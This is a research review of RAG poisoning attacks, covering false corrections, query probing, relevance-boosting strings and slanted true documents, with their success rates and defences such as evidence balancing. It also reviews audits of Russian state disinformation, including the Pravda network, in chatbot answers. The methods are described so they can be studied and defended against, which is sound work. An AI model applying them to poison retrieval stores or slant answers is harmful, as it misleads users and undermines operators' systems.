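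The researchers trained a small language model to write poisoned texts of about 30 words. Its training score rose when stand-in retrievers rated the text as similar to the question and a stand-in model gave the desired response. The score also rose if the text read fluently, worked for several phrasings of the question and still worked after a random cut.

In the main test, the system stored passages of up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and fetched three at a time. On questions about the Harry Potter books, Confundo produced the chosen wrong answer 88% of the time. The next best attack, AuthChain, which backs its false claim with a chain of invented evidence, reached 54% against Llama 3 8B. These questions may be easy targets because a novel often describes a scene only once, so few other passages would contradict a false account.

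Rephrasing the questions cut Confundo's success rate by only 7%, compared with 40% to 50% for the other attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found drops much smaller than 40% in their tests on Natural Questions, where rephrasing lowered the success rate of CorruptRAG-AS from 97% to 91% and that of one-text PoisonedRAG from 69% to 65%. The stores, passage lengths and models all differed, so it is hard to tell how much the natural variety of users' questions would protect an operator.

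*Confundo* also tests two goals other than a chosen wrong answer, one of which is to slant the system's opinions. On controversial questions, such as whether AI benefits humanity, the attack raised the share of Qwen3 8B's responses with a negative tone from 6% to 60%. Two earlier attacks designed to shift opinions reached 10% at most. A sentiment classifier judged the tone, which is only a rough guide to bias because a response can criticise both sides harshly or make a one-sided case in cheerful language.

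The other goal is hallucination, where the attacker wants the system to invent something instead of giving the correct answer. The hallucination rate rose from 6% to 98% with Qwen3 8B and from 2% to 95% with Llama 3 8B. This goal is easier to reach because almost any false or irrelevant content counts, but the user may also notice more easily. In the paper's example, someone who asks how to fold a quilt gets a reply that has nothing to do with quilts.

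This kind of attack could also be used defensively. The researchers built a homepage for a fictitious academic and protected it with poisoned text that human visitors could not see. A RAG system that had copied the page without this text answered 40 questions about the academic correctly, but only 2 of them after copying the protected version. Write access is not a problem here, because the site's owner plants the text and the RAG system's operator copies it without permission.

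### A few questions before a single write

Many deployed systems are chatbots that anyone can question. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) studies an attacker who has this ordinary access and sees only the chatbot's answers. The attacker can ask six questions, write one document, and then ask one more question to see whether the attack worked, but cannot revise the document or write another.

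The attacker uses the first question to learn the system's current answer, and the other five to learn which sources it relies on, which gaps in its knowledge it reports and what would change its answer. The attacker then writes a false correction, which says the current answer used to be right and presents the new one as a later revision. The attacker does all drafting and testing on their own models, so the operator sees no failed attempts.

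An attack counts as successful only if the attacker's document is among the five retrieved texts and the response endorses the false answer. Responses that hedge, refuse or merely mention the false claim count as failures, which makes this test stricter than looking for the target answer anywhere in the response. A language model judges whether each response endorses the false answer. The researchers reviewed 150 of its decisions by hand and found 98% of them correct.

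Zhao and colleagues tested their attack on the full datasets, with millions of genuine passages. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 82% of Natural Questions, 82% of HotpotQA and 40% of MS-MARCO. CorruptRAG-AK, an older attack, reached 65%, 49% and 60% under the same conditions, doing better only on MS-MARCO. A larger model did not reliably help the defender, as the new attack still succeeded on 74%, 81% and 50% against Llama 3 70B. ASTUTE, a defence that weighs the fetched texts against the model's own knowledge, cut the new attack's success rates against Llama 3.1 8B to 30%, 46% and 21%.

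The preliminary questions may have contributed little. Without them, success on Natural Questions was 73% instead of 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078). The gap was 5 points on HotpotQA, and on MS-MARCO the attack did 1 point better without the questions. Limiting or monitoring suspicious questions would therefore not necessarily stop this attack.

How the document treated the correct answer mattered more. Leaving the correct answer out of the false correction lowered success on Natural Questions from 82% to 60%. A version that flatly denied the correct answer reached 73%, not significantly different from 82%. This supports the reasoning behind CorruptRAG, that a lone poisoned text does better if it explains away the evidence against it. But even a false assertion with no explanation succeeded 55% of the time.

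### One attack, several success rates

Several of these researchers retested CorruptRAG-AK, so their results show how much a success rate depends on the test. The figures below are all for questions from Natural Questions, with one poisoned text per question.

| Test | Target system | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Four OpenAI models | 85–95% |
| RAG Security Bench | GPT-4o-mini, original store | 88% |
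| RAG Security Bench | GPT-4o-mini, 30 correct texts added per question | 20% |
| Korn | GPT-5-mini, ordinary RAG | 81.9% |
| Korn | GPT-5-mini, recursive design | 24.4% |
| *ToxicRAG* | Four small open models, very small store | 73–77% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four open models, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 42–78% |

The attack did best in the paper that introduced it. Researchers may put less effort into tuning a rival attack than their own, but the models, stores and definitions of success also differed between papers. A new attack's lead of a few points is therefore weak evidence of the danger to a particular deployment, because the system's design and the supply of correct texts can make a difference of more than 50 points.

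### Which assumptions remain

The table compares the attackers. *RefineRAG* (2026), which adjusts individual words to raise a text's similarity score, still allowed the attacker five texts per question.

| Attack | Goal | What the attacker knows | Texts | Queries to the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Chosen wrong answer | Exact question | 5 per question | None | 91–99% |
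| *RefineRAG* | Chosen wrong answer | Exact question | 5 per question | None | 81–90% |
| CorruptRAG | Chosen wrong answer | Exact question and correct answer | 1 per question | None | 84–98% |
| *ToxicRAG* | Chosen wrong answer | Exact question | 1 per question | None | 61–91% |
| *MIRAGE* | False version of one fact | A genuine source document, not the question | 1 per fact | None | 59–96% |
| *MIRAGE* | False versions of many facts | A genuine source document, not the question | 1 per source document | None | 16–19% |
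| *Confundo* | Chosen wrong answer | Meaning of the question, not the wording | 1 per question | None | 88% with the expected wording |
| *Confundo* | Negative opinion | Meaning of the question, not the wording | 1 per question | None | 60% of responses negative (Qwen3 8B) |
| *Confundo* | Hallucination | Meaning of the question and the answer to avoid | 1 per question | None | 95–98% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Chosen wrong answer | Exact question, correct answer and the chatbot's replies | 1 per question | 6 before, 1 after | 40–82% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

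Attackers can evidently succeed with one text, without knowing the user's exact words or anything about the retriever or model. They still have to choose a subject in advance. These tests also involve only one attacker at a time, and *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) cites recent benchmarks suggesting that single-attacker success rates can mislead when several attackers compete over the same answer.

All of these studies assume that the attacker's text gets into the collection. *InceptionRAG* (2026) defends this by arguing that many systems take in unverified material, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues point to Wikipedia and Reddit. These arguments show that an attacker can post text somewhere, but not that it will stay up or reach the collection. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov treat both as open questions in their work on forum comments and research agents. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this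 step, in a case study that used live models and a website they controlled, but it did not involve getting text onto anyone else's site.

An attacker can more plausibly add one document than many, but one document gives the attacker only one chance to succeed. An operator can make such an attack less likely by controlling who may add documents, even without improving the language model.

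## Russian state disinformation in chatbot answers

An operator can control who adds documents to a private store, but not who publishes on the live web. A publisher aligned with a state can set up sites and post any number of articles on them, hoping that AI search will find them. Researchers have studied this attacker mostly through Russian examples, by asking commercial chatbots about false claims and classifying the answers. In one audit, 5% of answers repeated a false claim, while in another about 70% did.

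The attacker wants chatbots to repeat claims that favour the Russian state, or at least to cite its outlets as ordinary sources, on many subjects and in many languages. It has no inside knowledge of the search engines or language models, but it can question public chatbots as often as it likes. Most laboratory attackers write one to five texts for a chosen question, whereas a state-aligned publisher may publish millions of articles without targeting any particular question. The publisher cannot make a search engine return these articles, and an AI company that recognises its sites can exclude them.

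### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified it in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. The Finnish company CheckFirst and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, later linked the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) describes several hundred portals aimed at countries in Europe, Africa and Asia.

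Almost everything the Pravda network publishes is copied from state media, government bodies and pro-Kremlin influencers, then spread across sites that look independent of one another. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, found 207 of them on the network, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025). The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. By 2025 it had 370 sites and published about six million, according to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*, a Portuguese article on NewsGuard's work.

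The sites have almost no genuine traffic or social media following, according to the online journal Riddle. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, found them so awkward for human visitors that it inferred their main purpose was automated distribution. The group coined the term "LLM grooming", which its *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* defines as mass-producing and duplicating false narratives online to manipulate the output of language models.

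Statements by Russian propagandists also support the case for such an intention. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. Dougan told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

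Leaked plans are more direct evidence, but they come from a different organisation, the Social Design Agency, which the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the agency's "Project 2026". The plans included clones of Wikipedia, fake think tanks and reference sites built for AI developers to scrape. One proposal was to publish invented criminal allegations against Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, on a Wikipedia-style site before the country's June elections. An operation aimed at Germany set monthly quotas for influencing AI systems.

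These plans make it more plausible that the Pravda network also targets chatbots, but they don't prove it. Copying articles in bulk takes little effort, and a site may have few readers because it failed to attract them, not because it was meant for chatbots. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, add that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets, so propagandists' claims of success are poor evidence that the method works.

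### Live retrieval and training data

The network could affect answers through live retrieval, or through training data if a developer collects its pages and trains a later model on them. That model might then repeat a claim without searching, and blocking the network's sites would no longer prevent this.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examines how Russian disinformation could reach chatbots through their training data. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models, held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of the archive covers about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up only 0.002% of it. DFRLab nevertheless expects them to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, because there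 may be little other material on those subjects.

DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model, the openings of older propaganda articles and checked whether it could continue them. The researchers could not test whether the model had learned from Pravda itself, because its training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

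The same test failed on Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Archived pages may never reach a model, because developers such as Meta remove duplicates and filter for quality before training. A website's design can also keep its text out of the archive. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms that distributes state media, load their text through a script that Common Crawl does not run, so the archived copies are empty.

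The RT result shows that a model can memorise propaganda, but not that a chatbot would endorse it. Llama 3.1 405B Base was not trained for conversation and only continues a text. A chatbot asked whether the laboratories existed can also draw on articles that debunk the claim.

The evidence for live retrieval is more direct, because chatbots often link to the pages they use. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to Pravda sites in chatbot conversations, Wikipedia articles and Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts. Links in Wikipedia and Community Notes can bring the network's content into AI answers through sites that chatbots are more likely to treat as reliable.

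### Two audits of the network's claims

The most widely quoted figure comes from NewsGuard. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. They tested the chatbots on 15 claims that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. They put each claim to each chatbot as an innocent question, a leading question and a request from someone with bad intentions, which produced 450 answers. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5% of the answers repeated the claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

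Some of the prompts assumed the falsehood was true. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots confirmed the nonexistent ban, according to Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025). *Haversack of RAG*, a post on flyingpenguin's personal blog, reports that NewsGuard told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question, and that NewsGuard declined to release the full list of prompts. People do ask loaded questions, so the prompts test a real weakness, but the 33% figure does not show how chatbots answer neutral questions.

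Alyukov and colleagues ran a smaller audit on 22 April 2025. They submitted 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned falsehoods that major media had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites. Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

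NewsGuard's choice of claims cannot explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Its five prompts produced 160 of the 416 answers, so even if all 21 confirmations came from those prompts, their confirmation rate would be 13%. The remaining difference could come from the other ten claims, the extra chatbots, the way NewsGuard phrased its requests or how each team classified the answers. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's breakdown lists debunked claims separately, but outsiders cannot check the classification without the prompts and coding rules.

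In the smaller audit, 21 answers confirmed a falsehood, but only four of them used a Pravda link to support it. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited Pravda. The 17 confirmations without a supporting Pravda link may have drawn on Russian state media or another site that had copied the story, or the model may have made a mistake. An audit that counts only repeated claims therefore cannot show that they came from the Pravda network.

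Of the other 30 answers that cited Pravda, about two-thirds described its claims as unverified or connected them with disinformation, while the rest presented them as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

### Claims with little reliable coverage

Other audits looked beyond the Pravda network. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics* by Miller, Perry and Devine, a study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it.

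The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and asked five models about them in English, French and German. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) gives as an example the claim that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% endorsed the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

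OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 Mini, the model tested, was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT, and has since been retired. Mistral also distinguished the "raw" model in the study from its finished product, which has built-in reasoning and checks on context. The 16.6% figure therefore better reflects how small or older models behave in other companies' software than how ChatGPT answers its users. It still matters for those companies, which may not have added their own safeguards.

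In *AI Manipulation*, Miller and colleagues (2026) also argue that the foundation designed its sites for machines. They report that 98% of the pages they checked allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text, and that the models cited the foundation's content through 437 different links. The crawler setting is weak evidence of intent because, as the blog flyingpenguin points out, a common WordPress plugin applies it by default, and Demos's own page about the report has it too. The blog also objects that the models might have remembered the claims from training. Retrieval is the more likely explanation for the answers that contain the links, but the links do not show how the other answers arose.

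*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which analyses disinformation in online media, covers 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims. GDI chose claims that Russian state-aligned sites promote but mainstream media hardly cover. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

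A chatbot could repeat a claim without accepting it. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral answered differently each of the eight times GDI asked, sometimes saying there was no evidence and sometimes stating as fact that Russia controlled the village.

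Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. Those answers made up about 20% of all Claude's answers on contested claims and about 34% of Mistral's. These shares are easier to compare with NewsGuard's 33% than the headline figure of 70%, although GDI chose subjects on which a chatbot would have few other sources to draw on.

### Ordinary questions about an election

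In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) based their questions on what voters might want to know before an election, rather than on falsehoods. They work at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a research centre that NATO accredits but does not command. Over ten weeks around Latvia's parliamentary election on 3 October 2026, they put 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google's AI Overviews, and collected 18,263 answers. A parallel study of Sweden's election added 13,476, for a total of 31,739.

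They counted answers that cited at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state. They did not count false claims. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an article on an Estonian blog about propaganda, also gives their stricter count, which includes only answers that cited a source owned by such a state.

| Language of the question (Latvian election) | Cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | Cited a source owned by a hostile state |
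|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The broader count involves more judgement because the source cited most often was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. But the difference between languages is large on either count, and answers in Russian cited hostile sources more often than answers in Latvian on 52 of the 54 questions.

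Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that the Pravda network supplied only 44 of the 4,531 citations to hostile sources, or 1%. The assistants much more often cited Russia's foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and Ruwiki, a Russian online encyclopedia. A study limited to covert networks would have missed nearly all of the citations to hostile sources.

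Most answers to factual questions were accurate, and citing a hostile source did not usually make an answer wrong. Claude, for example, used Russia's Central Election Commission to describe how Latvian elections work. However, only 42 of the 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media named the outlet in the text. The study did not examine whether the answers changed any votes.

An earlier audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, also counted citations. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five western European languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state.

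### Why the results differ

The audits disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because they measured different things.

| Audit | Questions about | Answers | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 claims spread by the Pravda network | 450 | Repeats the claim | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Pro-Kremlin claims, 13 prompts | 416 | Confirms the claim | 5% |
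| Alyukov and colleagues | The same prompts | 416 | Cites a Pravda site | 8% |
| Miller and colleagues | 50 claims from a sanctioned foundation | 3,000 | Endorses the claim or treats it as legitimate debate | 16.6% |
| GDI | Claims with little mainstream coverage | 128 per model | Repeats the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |
| GDI | The same claims | 128 per model | Presents the claim as true | 20% and 34% |
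| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's election, in Russian | Part of 18,263 | Cites a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | 34.6% |

The choice of claims makes a large difference to the results, even when the same organisation does the testing. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested five false claims associated with the Pravda network, and chatbots repeated them as true in half the cases. That month, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) recorded a rate of just over 28% for ten false claims about topics in the news, across 11 chatbots. The rise from 33% in 2025 to half in 2026 does not prove that chatbots are getting worse, because five claims are few and they may have been harder than the earlier 15.

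The wording of a question also affects how often chatbots cite Russian sources. The Insider reports that in ISD's audit, chatbots cited them in answer to 11% of neutral questions, 18% of biased ones and 24% of openly manipulative ones. Similarly, in the Latvian study, 80% of answers cited a hostile source when researchers asked whether Russian speakers suffer discrimination in Latvia, compared with 56.7% when they asked neutrally about minority-language rights.

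The language of a question can affect whether a chatbot's answer is true, as well as which sources it cites. France 24 journalists asked Microsoft's Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a flying school in the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Copilot correctly rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Danish, Finnish and Slovene. Alyukov and colleagues tested only English, so their 5% figure may understate the problem in languages with fewer fact-checkers.

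Models also differ, even when they can search the same web. In the Latvian study, 57.5% of Gemini's Russian answers cited a hostile source, compared with 41.4% for Claude, 20% for Google's AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI Search. Gemini's rate was nearly three times that of AI Overviews, although Google makes both. In NewsGuard's general audit of August 2025, false-answer rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's chatbot, according to The Decoder.

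Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure. A NewsGuard audit in seven languages (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, in *AI Misinformation Monitor*) found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, but it counted refusals to answer as well as false claims, and a refusal may be unhelpful without spreading disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues, by contrast, did not count answers that presented a falsehood as one of several conflicting reports, which Miller and colleagues would probably have counted. Adding the ten or so such answers that cited Pravda would raise the 5% only to about 7%, though there may have been others that cited no Pravda site.

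These rates do not measure how often ordinary users receive such answers, because the researchers chose the questions. The American Sunlight Project estimated that chatbots give users in the EU at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. It took the number of people who use chatbots for news as a rough count of monthly visits, then used Google search data to estimate how many of those visits concerned Ukraine. It converted visits into answers and multiplied by the share of answers it considered Russian-influenced. The estimate is proportional to that share, on which the audits differ widely. If the true share were a fifth as large, the estimate would fall to 100,000.

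### Manipulation or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations they found to data voids rather than grooming. All 34 came in response to NewsGuard's specific prompts or prompts modelled on obscure Pravda stories, and none in response to the three prompts about widely debunked falsehoods. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda would have appeared across all kinds of prompts. They conclude that users will rarely see this material, because it appears only when someone asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail.

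Their result suggests that volume alone does not push Kremlin claims into answers on every subject. A test by the German broadcaster NDR also suggests this. Chatbots cited the Pravda network in only 2 of 30 queries, although its German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

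However, the result does not rule out deliberate manipulation through live retrieval. A propagandist can publish a false page that a retriever then selects because of a data void. An attacker who depends on retrieval should succeed mainly where there are few competing pages, which is the pattern Alyukov and colleagues found. Laboratory work on PoisonedRAG, a deliberate attack, supports this, because the attack succeeded much less often once researchers had added correct texts to the store. An article in Lawfare also treats data voids as something propagandists exploit.

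Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target voids, but they think the Pravda network does not. They argue that a network targeting voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a reasonable argument about the network's aims, but a network that publishes six million articles a year will fill many voids unintentionally. A propagandist who invents an event also creates a void, at least until somebody investigates, as happened with the Volnoye claim.

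The NATO centre's results don't fully support either explanation. The researchers attribute the differences between languages mainly to how AI assistants retrieve sources, not to coordinated interference. Citations of hostile sources did not increase before the Latvian election, which is evidence against a campaign timed for it. The steady rate is weaker evidence against long-term manipulation, because the researchers also describe decades of Russian efforts to influence Russian speakers abroad, which would affect the whole period equally.

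Hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, such as history and minority rights. However, a subject can be well documented in Latvian and still have few reliable sources in Russian, so a void may exist in only one language. Results from Sweden partly test this idea. There, 20.9% of answers in Russian cited hostile sources, compared with at most 0.6% in Arabic or Somali, which probably also have limited coverage of Swedish politics. Limited coverage alone is apparently not enough to make an assistant cite hostile sources. Someone must also have published hostile material in that language, and the assistant must not exclude it.

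GDI tested whether blocking a list of 191 suspect sites would change Claude's answers. Blocked sites appeared in the search results for only one of 34 matched answers, down from 30 without the block. Claude still agreed with the false claim about as often in both conditions, in 10 and 13 of the 34 answers. The sample is too small to show that blocking has no effect, but the claims evidently also reached Claude by other routes, perhaps through sites that were not on the list.

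AI companies can easily block the Pravda network's sites, and Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a European organisation that studies algorithms, thinks every chatbot should exclude known propaganda sites. In the NATO centre's data, though, blocking Pravda would have removed only 1% of the citations to hostile sources. Companies can also exclude state media. Shortly before the Latvian election, Claude almost stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the state news agency RIA Novosti, which may reflect a change in its search system or filters. Blocking Pravda and state media would not address local outlets such as bb.lv, which are harder to classify, or questions for which nobody has published a reliable answer in the user's language.

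## One-sided answers on contested public questions

A fact-checker can establish whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, but not whether people should become vegetarian. An attacker who wants to influence a chatbot's answers about vegetarianism succeeds if the chatbot favours the attacker's side more often than it otherwise would, even if it states nothing false.

The attacker therefore wants answers across a whole topic to take one stance, for or against. Someone making up their mind about vegetarianism may ask about health, cost, animal welfare or the climate without ever asking whether to become vegetarian, so an attack on one exact wording would miss most of their questions. Researchers also have to measure these attacks differently. As with product recommendations, they have to compare many answers with and without the poisoned text, here by the stance each answer takes.

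### Topic-FlipRAG

*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium, describes an attack of this kind. The objective has the same form as PoisonedRAG's, except that the attacker maximises the share of questions on a topic that receive the chosen stance instead of a chosen answer. The attacker can question the system, see which documents it used and alter a few documents, for instance by editing Wikipedia, but cannot inspect the retriever or the language model. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, object that few attackers have both this access and the expertise to edit documents on the subject convincingly.

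The attacker starts with documents that already argue for the chosen side but rank too low for the retriever to fetch. In the first stage, a language model works out which points users are likely to ask about and adds the missing ones to each document through small wording changes. These edits may change at most about a fifth of the text and must preserve its general meaning and stance. In the second stage, the attacker adds a short string of words that raises the document's relevance to all the questions at once, using a public ranking model as a stand-in for the hidden retriever. Most of this effort goes into meeting the retrieval condition. The generation condition is easier to meet because the documents were already one-sided.

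Gong and colleagues took their documents from ProCon.org, a website that gives pro and con arguments on more than 80 topics. They used GPT-4o to write up to 40 questions per topic. For each side of each topic, they altered the five documents least relevant to the questions. The system retrieved three documents per question and answered with one of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B.

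A larger model scored each answer 0 if it opposed the proposition, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it supported it. The researchers measured how much the scores changed after the attack. If an attack turned one answer in four from neutral to supportive and did not change the rest, the average change would be 0.25.

The paper's headline figure is an average change of about 0.5, but answers on contested questions vary from run to run, and the average change was about 0.24 even without an attack. The table gives the change after subtracting this variation. The ranges cover both language models and both directions of attack.

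| Retriever | Topic-FlipRAG | PoisonedRAG, adapted to a whole topic |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.24–0.26 | 0.09–0.14 |
| ANCE | 0.18–0.23 | 0.09–0.13 |
| DPR | 0.19–0.23 | 0.08–0.20 |

A net change of 0.25 is noticeable but far from full control of the answers on a topic. The measure is also flawed because it uses the absolute size of each change, so it counts answers that moved away from the attacker's side as well. Other results suggest that most of the movement was toward the attacker's side. In one set of tests, the share of fetched documents that favoured that side rose from 43% to 70%. Answers about binge-watching went from mixed to mostly supportive or mostly opposed, depending on the attacker's goal.

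The attack needed both stages for its full effect. With Llama 3.1, the full attack produced a net change of 0.37 in this set of tests, compared with 0.10 for the edits alone and 0.12 for the added string alone. The effect also varied by subject. Attacks that argued against a proposition moved Llama's answers by about 0.37 on society and culture but only 0.12 on education.

A poisoned document can apparently rank highly for many questions only if they are fairly alike. Gong and colleagues also tried the attack on 29 groups of search questions from MS MARCO, chosen to be more varied than the ProCon questions. Even when the attacker had full access to the ranking model, only 18% of the target passages reached the top 50 results, and the RAG system in the main test read only the top three. The same group's 2026 follow-up, *DiscourseFlip*, nevertheless widens the target from one topic to a network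 of related ones.

Gong and colleagues tried three defences. Perplexity scores couldn't reliably separate altered documents from untouched ones because the two groups' scores overlapped too much. Hiding random words in each document before the retriever scored it weakened the attack substantially only when enough words were hidden to harm ordinary retrieval too. Reordering the results with a second retriever helped a little. The defences target unusual wording or dependence on one retriever, and none checks whether the fetched documents favour one side.

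*FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier attack by the same group, targeted a single question on each of 30 topics. The researchers got the chatbot to copy out the texts it had retrieved, then used these to train an imitation of its retriever. Across several retrievers and language models, the attack flipped the stance of 30% to 57% of answers, compared with 7% to 10% without an attack. PoisonedRAG flipped answers about as often but was easier to detect. A spam filter that flagged 7% of untouched documents caught 98% of PoisonedRAG's texts and 25% of FlippedRAG's.

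### True statements and a slanted selection

Topic-FlipRAG and FlippedRAG both add words meant for the retriever, and a better filter might learn to recognise those words. But an attacker can do without them. Wu and Saxena showed that someone with no access to existing documents could shift answers by adding true but slanted passages. Yang, Dong and colleagues call this stance poisoning in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (October 2026) and concentrate on defending against it.

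The researchers asked 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, using a store of about 52,000 documents. For each topic, they added between two and seven documents that argued for the same side, which a language model had written from genuine ProCon passages. Two annotators checked 252 of the 588 planted documents and found that the source passages supported every verifiable claim, but they did not independently check whether the sources were right.

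Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question from five documents, and another model scored the answers +1 for support, 0 for neutrality and −1 for opposition. Without poisoning, the average score was +0.04. Two planted documents per topic raised it to +0.12 when they argued for the proposition and lowered it to −0.13 when they argued against it. With seven planted documents, the averages were +0.37 and −0.33, a shift equivalent to about a third of the answers moving one step in the attacker's direction.

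The seven planted documents made up an average of 18.9% of the for-and-against material on a topic, and fewer than two of the five documents that the model read. The shift was at least as large as the net change in Topic-FlipRAG, whose scale has steps of the same size. This suggests that an attacker may gain little from covert edits and added strings where the retriever already rates the planted documents as relevant. It doesn't show that plain true texts work better, because the two experiments used different models and numbers of documents.

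Fact-checking cannot catch this attack because every claim passes. Consistency checks flag documents that disagree with the others or stand apart from them. They fail here because genuine documents on a contested question already disagree, and a planted argument resembles genuine arguments for the same side. Yang and colleagues therefore expect defences such as TrustRAG, which groups texts by similarity, to miss the attack. Checks on the finished answer miss it too. A standard faithfulness test measures whether the answer reflects its sources, so an answer that accurately summarises five one-sided documents would score well.

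The RobustRAG defence has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the results. It does not depend on similarity, but it was designed for factual questions, where a poisoned text usually contains one specific wrong answer. In tests by Chen and colleagues, FlippedRAG still flipped 40% to 47% of answers when RobustRAG was in use.

### Balancing the evidence

Yang and colleagues' defence balances the documents given to the language model, without trying to identify the planted ones. The retriever fetches 50 documents, and a small classifier labels the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system then picks the two highest-ranked documents on each side and one neutral one. If a category runs short, the system searches the remaining 30, and if that fails, it uses the next document in the ranking. Finally, it warns the language model that the documents may be unbalanced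 and instructs it to weigh the best evidence on each side.

The table compares this method with simpler ones at the highest level of poisoning. A score near 0 means supportive and opposing answers roughly cancelled out.

| How the system chose five documents | Planted documents among the five (for / against) | Average stance, planted texts argue for | Average stance, planted texts argue against |
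|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 1.7 / 1.4 | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Top five, with the warning | 1.7 / 1.4 | +0.26 | −0.29 |
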